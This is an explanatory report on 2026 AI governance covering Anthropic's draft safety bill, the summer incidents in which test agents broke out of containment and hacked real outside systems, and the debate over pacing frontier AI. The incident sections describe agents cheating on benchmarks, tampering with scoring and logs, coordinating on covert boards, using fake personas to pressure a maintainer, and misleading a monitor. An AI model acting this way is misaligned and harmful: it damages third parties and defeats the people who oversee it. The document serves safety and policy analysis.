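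Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outside assessor would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risks unacceptable. Companies would also have to meet strong security standards and report incidents promptly. Amodei acknowledged that even these measures might not be enough if AI became less like an aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material.

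The proposal goes well beyond the three state laws, none of which requires a developer to pass an outside test before release. It also fits poorly with the strategy of learning through transparency, because Amodei changed his mind in response to a model his own company had built, not because of evidence from the transparency laws. When he wrote, California's law had been in force for about five months, and New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

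In October, Politico reported that it had obtained a confidential draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill's main condition was that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

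*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court to allow it. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

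The draft infuriated safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent. The suspension of Mythos 5 in June supports this criticism, since under the draft the government would have had to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent before suspending the model. The draft also would not require evaluators to have a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

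Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to stop any model with unacceptable risks in four areas, but the draft allowed this only when disaster was imminent and omitted automated research from the grounds for blocking a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a bill offered to Congress will fall short of its author's ideal, but objected that Anthropic had chosen such a weak one as a starting point for negotiation.

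Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single federal standard could be an improvement if it were at least as strict as the laws it replaced. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own only if the federal one requires equally rigorous audits. But Congress can override that condition. If it passed a bill like the leaked draft before 2028, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

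## The AI hacking incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the models to do this, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems during tests, and AISI, the British institute, disclosed that models it was testing had targeted strangers online. As far as anyone has found, the incidents did little lasting damage.

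### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into software and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

The agents had turned an internal server into a message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first note appeared on 12 May, during training, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know what the earlier signs meant. Security staff rebuilt the server, unintentionally erasing the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July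 the agents had built another board.

From 10 July, agents searched Hugging Face for answers to their tasks. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first statement that the agents also used four accounts on other services without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an AI system had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July.

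OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days at its offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

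Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. This effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had found the flag.

Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

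To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters it uses on public products. It had also built monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

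On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had set aside internal safety warnings. In its August account, OpenAI had said that it failed to recognise and pass on early warning signs. Better alarms and clearer procedures can fix that kind of failure, but they do little if executives hear a warning and go ahead anyway. To prevent that, someone outside the chain of command needs the power to stop the work.

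### Claude outside its tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against misuse.

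Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached a database of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two companies that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

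In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

AISI's incident was different because the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. It had also turned off the developers' filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several of the actions came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

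On 9 October, Anthropic reported less serious behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. The form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, and the model used the form to send a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

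| Incident | How the tester found out | Time before the tester noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Security alert, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack | 9 days | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Search of old records | Three months or more for the earliest | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Further search | About seven months | 9 September |
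| AISI's test | Security alert | Up to 3 days | 4 August |
| False police tip | Anthropic's review | About two months, including reporting | 9 October |

Even AISI, which found its incident fastest, relied on general network monitoring rather than watching the test. The long delays at Anthropic matter more for judging society's readiness. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, caught the intruders, but ordinary companies did not and would probably never have known if Anthropic had not looked. Other developers may have similar incidents in records that nobody has searched.

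### Misaligned models or careless tests

At first Anthropic thought its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. On this view, Claude attacked real companies because its testers had told it that everything it could reach was part of an exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took much the same view of Anthropic's later findings, stressing that no model had decided to break out.

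There is good evidence that the test conditions mattered. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness. AISI had set up some tasks incorrectly, so the agent thought they had no legitimate solution. It also never told the agents to leave real people alone. But in some runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

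By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted having relied on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 partway through the recorded attack and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed individual results from the attack to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

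Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and was willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The first fault also weakens oversight. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as a simulation.

AISI reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). AISI rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that the model often attacked people even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but weaker. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

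It is less clear whether newer models are better. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, it might behave differently in real use. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

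Careless training can also produce misaligned models. In an experiment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating or could tempt a model to cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies. It had not behaved nearly as badly before this training. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause, and it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

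Careless testing best explains how Claude reached strangers' systems, and misalignment best explains why it kept attacking them after signs that they were real. The OpenAI case is harder to blame on an open internet connection, because its agents first had to break out of containment. Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But isolation can't be the whole solution, because many customers connect agents to the internet for work that requires it.

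### How near misses breed complacency

People often learn the wrong lesson from a narrow escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the failed one. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

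NASA had made this mistake with real spacecraft. Insulating foam had broken off and struck the space shuttle on many flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 foam damage destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew of seven.

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

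OpenAI's response to the server outage fits the first pattern. Staff repaired the visible damage and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were breaking into another company. AISI acknowledges making the same error more slowly. It had judged unrestricted internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The companies responded far more strongly after July, once an outside company had suffered a breach and the public knew about it. Their choice of words may affect how long that stronger response lasts. Both of the following descriptions can be accurate, but "warning shot" describes a disaster that almost happened, while "minimal real-world impact", Anthropic's description of its October cases, makes it easier to move on.

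### What the companies and testers changed

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The company now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they have access to tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

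Anthropic paused its hacking tests and some of its riskier training, and built a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also gave its testing partners a set of rules:

- keep tests off the internet by default, and verify this before each one
- let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
- check that the task has a legitimate solution
- tell the model what it must not do, since "you should not access the internet" still works if someone has left a connection open
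- monitor the test continuously and end it if the model exceeds its limits.

In October Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitors reliably caught such behaviour. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions immediately.

Several of these measures meet the definition of a course correction, because the companies slowed down in response to a risk. But some of Anthropic's larger efforts were not responses to these incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and froze changes to its training tasks for a month, and both efforts began in April, before anyone had discovered the incidents. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards partly because of the incidents and partly because of its next model's abilities.

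Both companies slowed or paused some work, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the changes concern how they train and test models. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators find the causes of the worst ones. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an investigation of at least eight weeks, in which its employees may share confidential information with METR.

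### Focusing events and governments

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who developed the theory in *After Disaster* (1997), defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and companies have less chance to settle on a convenient account before anyone else hears about the event.

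Such an event changes policy only if people make use of it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is one of Birkland's main examples. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills. Environmental groups already wanted stricter rules, and pictures of oil-covered birds made their case easy to understand. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Where no organised group is ready to demand change, a disaster may bring little more than emergency aid.

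The Hugging Face attack meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, it affected an identifiable company, and it showed that worse harm was possible. Some people also had proposals ready. But the attack injured no one and produced no memorable pictures. The public depended heavily on the developers for the facts, and the first accounts made the incidents look milder than they were. OpenAI's initial statement did not convey that hundreds of agents had taken part, and Anthropic took six weeks to withdraw its claim that the problem was mainly operational.

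On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The attack also strengthened later calls for a slowdown. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, but under existing law.

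No new federal law has passed, and the clearest change inside a government was at AISI, which rewrote its own testing rules. But the oil spill law took 17 months, and only four and a half have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, so it is too early to conclude that the incidents won't lead to legislation. The companies changed their procedures within weeks, and they can drop the new ones just as fast until a law requires them.

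## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make "pacing" possible. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. By December, the heads of several AI companies supported the idea, the White House had responded with a voluntary agreement, and Anthropic had postponed a training run.

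### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

Anthropic had raised the possibility in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause if several well-funded developers in more than one country agreed to stop on the same terms. It also wanted a credible way to show that they had slowed down, and suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call did not seem genuine and that Amodei probably wanted to continue at full speed.

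In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, the employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The request therefore came partly from the companies themselves, not only from their staff.

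The Decoder pointed out that the signatories did not all want the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Dean Ball, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". In Ball's view, pacing would prevent a future acceleration and might not slow what companies are doing now.

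On 4 September the lead sponsors of the three state AI laws wrote to the developers too. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, which implied that their own laws would not be enough.

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* appeared before Amodei's, which links to it. Internal results led Pachocki to expect rapid progress to continue until AI was increasingly driving its own development. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is needed. He added that broader interventions were also required.

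A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building these systems sincerely believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that this was correct and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, but senior employees rarely agree in public with someone who has just resigned in protest.

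On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to Parekh (2026). Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of them had said which upcoming models they would delay as a result.

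### Three steps and how to verify them

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Access to training matters because OpenAI's agents started their message board during training, long before customers could use them.

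In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Verification matters at every step because, as the payoff table for two companies showed, a company has little reason to wait unless it can see that its rivals are waiting too. Evaluators could tell a company, for example, whether a rival had secretly begun a training run, but only if they work inside every leading company. If only Anthropic admits them, its rivals can find out whether it is keeping its word, but it still has no way to check on them.

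Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator under the September plan could report a broken promise but could not fine the company or stop its work. This is a good objection to relying on evaluators alone, but even without penalties they would be useful if several companies sincerely wanted to slow down and only needed a reason to trust one another.

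Verification between countries is harder. Inspectors under an arms treaty can count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, and a government that distrusts foreign inspectors may not let them in. The Toda Peace Institute thinks decades of arms control offer ways to verify agreements between rivals that have little trust in each other. It also argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow, and wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

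### The November outline

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and has five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model whenever it began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
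3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** A company whose model reached a specified level of capability could not continue training or deploying it without matching progress in safety and security.

The second principle adds the penalty that Karpf found missing. It is much stricter than Anthropic's October draft bill, which allowed such a penalty only if disaster was imminent. That draft would have overridden some state laws, but Amodei now wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

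The speed limit is the newest idea. Companies have used AI for years in routine parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or able to follow the work. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially.

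Anthropic promised a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security work. This exception is sensible, but somebody has to decide which research counts as safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer and also better at building its successor. An evaluator who could read the researchers' logs might settle such cases, but rivals could not do so from a press release.

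### How much time a wait would gain

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old model would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the delay is 30 days. The delay recurs with each new model and gets longer if the improvements get larger.

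*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both add up these losses using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
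|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | about 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days |

The two analyses agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they share a model. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The estimates also generously assume that companies start waiting in January 2027 and wait after every small improvement. A company that waited only after major new models would lose less time.

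Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On these estimates, the wait he wants Congress to require would gain about four months, and Anthropic's own wait about one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes generous assumptions, that six more generations remain before AI escapes human control and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which is within Amodei's range, but only if research stopped completely during each wait.

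Amodei's outline relies on more than the wait, since its fifth principle could hold a model back for much longer. How long would depend on where legislators set the thresholds and how quickly safety research advanced. Lifland also sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice, because a company that has tried a short wait will know better how to carry out a long one.

### Whether China would gain

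The most common objection is that China would catch up while American companies waited. Amodei rejects a unilateral halt partly for this reason, but he argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China, mainly through tighter controls on chips. He supports three bills on chip controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security).

Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of about four months would fit within that lead, but a delay of a year or two would not. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American models in December, which leaves even less room. A longer slowdown would do more for safety, but it would depend more on China slowing down too, or on export controls working better than they have so far.

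In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Amodei could answer that a small lead becomes a large one if AI starts improving itself. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes that powerful, it is unclear why the country that built it would still control it.

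This last point weakens the objection more than it weakens the plan. A country gains little by building the most advanced AI first if the main danger is that nobody can control it, but being first matters a great deal if the main danger is a hostile government using AI that obeys it. Most people in the debate fear both dangers but disagree about which is more likely.

### Antitrust law and established companies

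Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking American antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply together. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argue that suitably structured safety talks can take place without one.

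The problem applies to a private agreement to delay models, but it largely goes away if Congress requires the delay, because each company is then obeying a law rather than making a deal with its competitors. The November outline takes this approach. Companies can also share safety methods or give the same evaluators access without agreeing on when to release anything. An exemption would be most useful for a quick agreement made before Congress acts, but that is also when the public would have the least protection against abuse.

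Critics also suspect that slowing down suits the companies already in front. Trent writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares and reportedly telling investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay the share sale. He concludes that the industry should not police itself, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

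The suspicion that Anthropic wants protection from competitors fits some of the five principles better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same for a company with many customers as for one with few, so they could discourage new competitors, although the outline exempts anyone well behind the frontier. The speed limit fits the suspicion poorly, because the company with the best model has to stop using it for a while, and the companies behind it can catch up.

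### Measuring progress and using the time

A speed limit requires a way to measure speed. One supporter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, admitted to having "no idea" how to do it. The waiting period avoids part of the problem, since a date is much easier to check than a rate of progress. But the law would still have to define a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none significant by itself.

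Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a limit would apply continuously, so no one would have to judge when a model had crossed a threshold. The weakness of such a limit is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Lifland also expects that arguments over which models to block will be unavoidable, because no one can assess the risks well, but would still rather give governments the power to block models than leave the decision to companies.

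Evaluators can at least supply better evidence. Anthropic gave METR access in October, and METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If such estimates become routine, a regulator could use them to see whether a limit was working, but one estimate from one company is not enough to set the limit.

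Companies could also waste the time by continuing the same research slightly more slowly and ending up with the same safety problems. Anthropic says it used its own delay to move dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety and security, begin moving over 100 more, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. The staff moves are a better sign, because they slow capability research as well as speeding up safety work.

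Anthropic could have moved them without delaying a model, but with the delay their work could affect the model before training begins. Amodei also wants the public to have more time to deliberate about how society uses AI. It is harder to check whether the time is being used for that, and nobody has scheduled any deliberation.

### A full halt, or no slowdown

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and he first understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85.

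Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because no one will know with confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. The American lead over China is much too short for that. He therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then wants an international slowdown to be negotiated. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as competition with China allowed.

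Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The main disagreement is over how hard alignment is. If it takes only careful engineering and a year or two, as Amodei hopes, a pause gives up benefits such as new medicines for little extra safety. If it takes a decade, a plan that gains four months mostly postpones the disaster. No experiment has settled how hard alignment is, but there is some reason to doubt that it is nearly solved, given how Mythos 5 behaved after signs that its targets were real.

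In November the argument turned to whether one company should stop alone, which supporters call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued with him. Häggström supports SURA on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The standard reply, which appears in Anthropic's safety policy, is that less careful developers would then set the pace. Nobody has tried stopping alone, and whether it would help depends largely on whether it moved governments to act.

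Others see no need to slow down. Huang dissented from the September call, and said at the White House that month that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think institutions set the pace of AI's effects, which also makes a slowdown seem less urgent, though they favour institutional reform. The strongest argument against slowing is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei knows the harm of such delays well, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is weaker as a reason to let models build their successors without a wait, because delaying AI research by a few months would postpone a cure by about as long.

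### Washington's answer

The US government rejected the idea that it should impose a slower pace. Washington called Amodei's September essay a hoax, according to Parekh. President Trump resisted new safety rules, and instead invited the companies to the White House on 29 September to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

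- the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from hacking other systems
- an internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

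The accord has no legal force, though it leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models. The reports go to the company's own board, so a rival would not learn from them whether it was safe to wait.

The promise of an outside auditor is still a real advance if the companies keep it, since Meta and xAI had made no such promise in response to Amodei's essay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's November outline as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that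 serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The government went a little further with China. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could save hours if an escaped model crossed from one country to the other, but it would not reveal how fast either country was developing AI. By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls for wider cooperation with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), so the third step of Amodei's plan has hardly begun.

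### Who has slowed down

| Response to the call | Examples by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Endorsements | OpenAI and Anthropic backed the employees' letter; Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Nadella backed Amodei's September essay |
| Promises | Six companies accepted the accord's four layers; Anthropic promised its 14-day wait; Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would withhold scaling "as needed" |
| Actions carried out | Anthropic admitted evaluators, postponed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |
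| Binding rules | None |

Anthropic provides the best evidence that a developer has slowed. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases until it has better classifiers to block misuse. These steps weaken its competitive position, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But other research continued, and Lifland used a model to estimate that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he considers this a slight underestimate.

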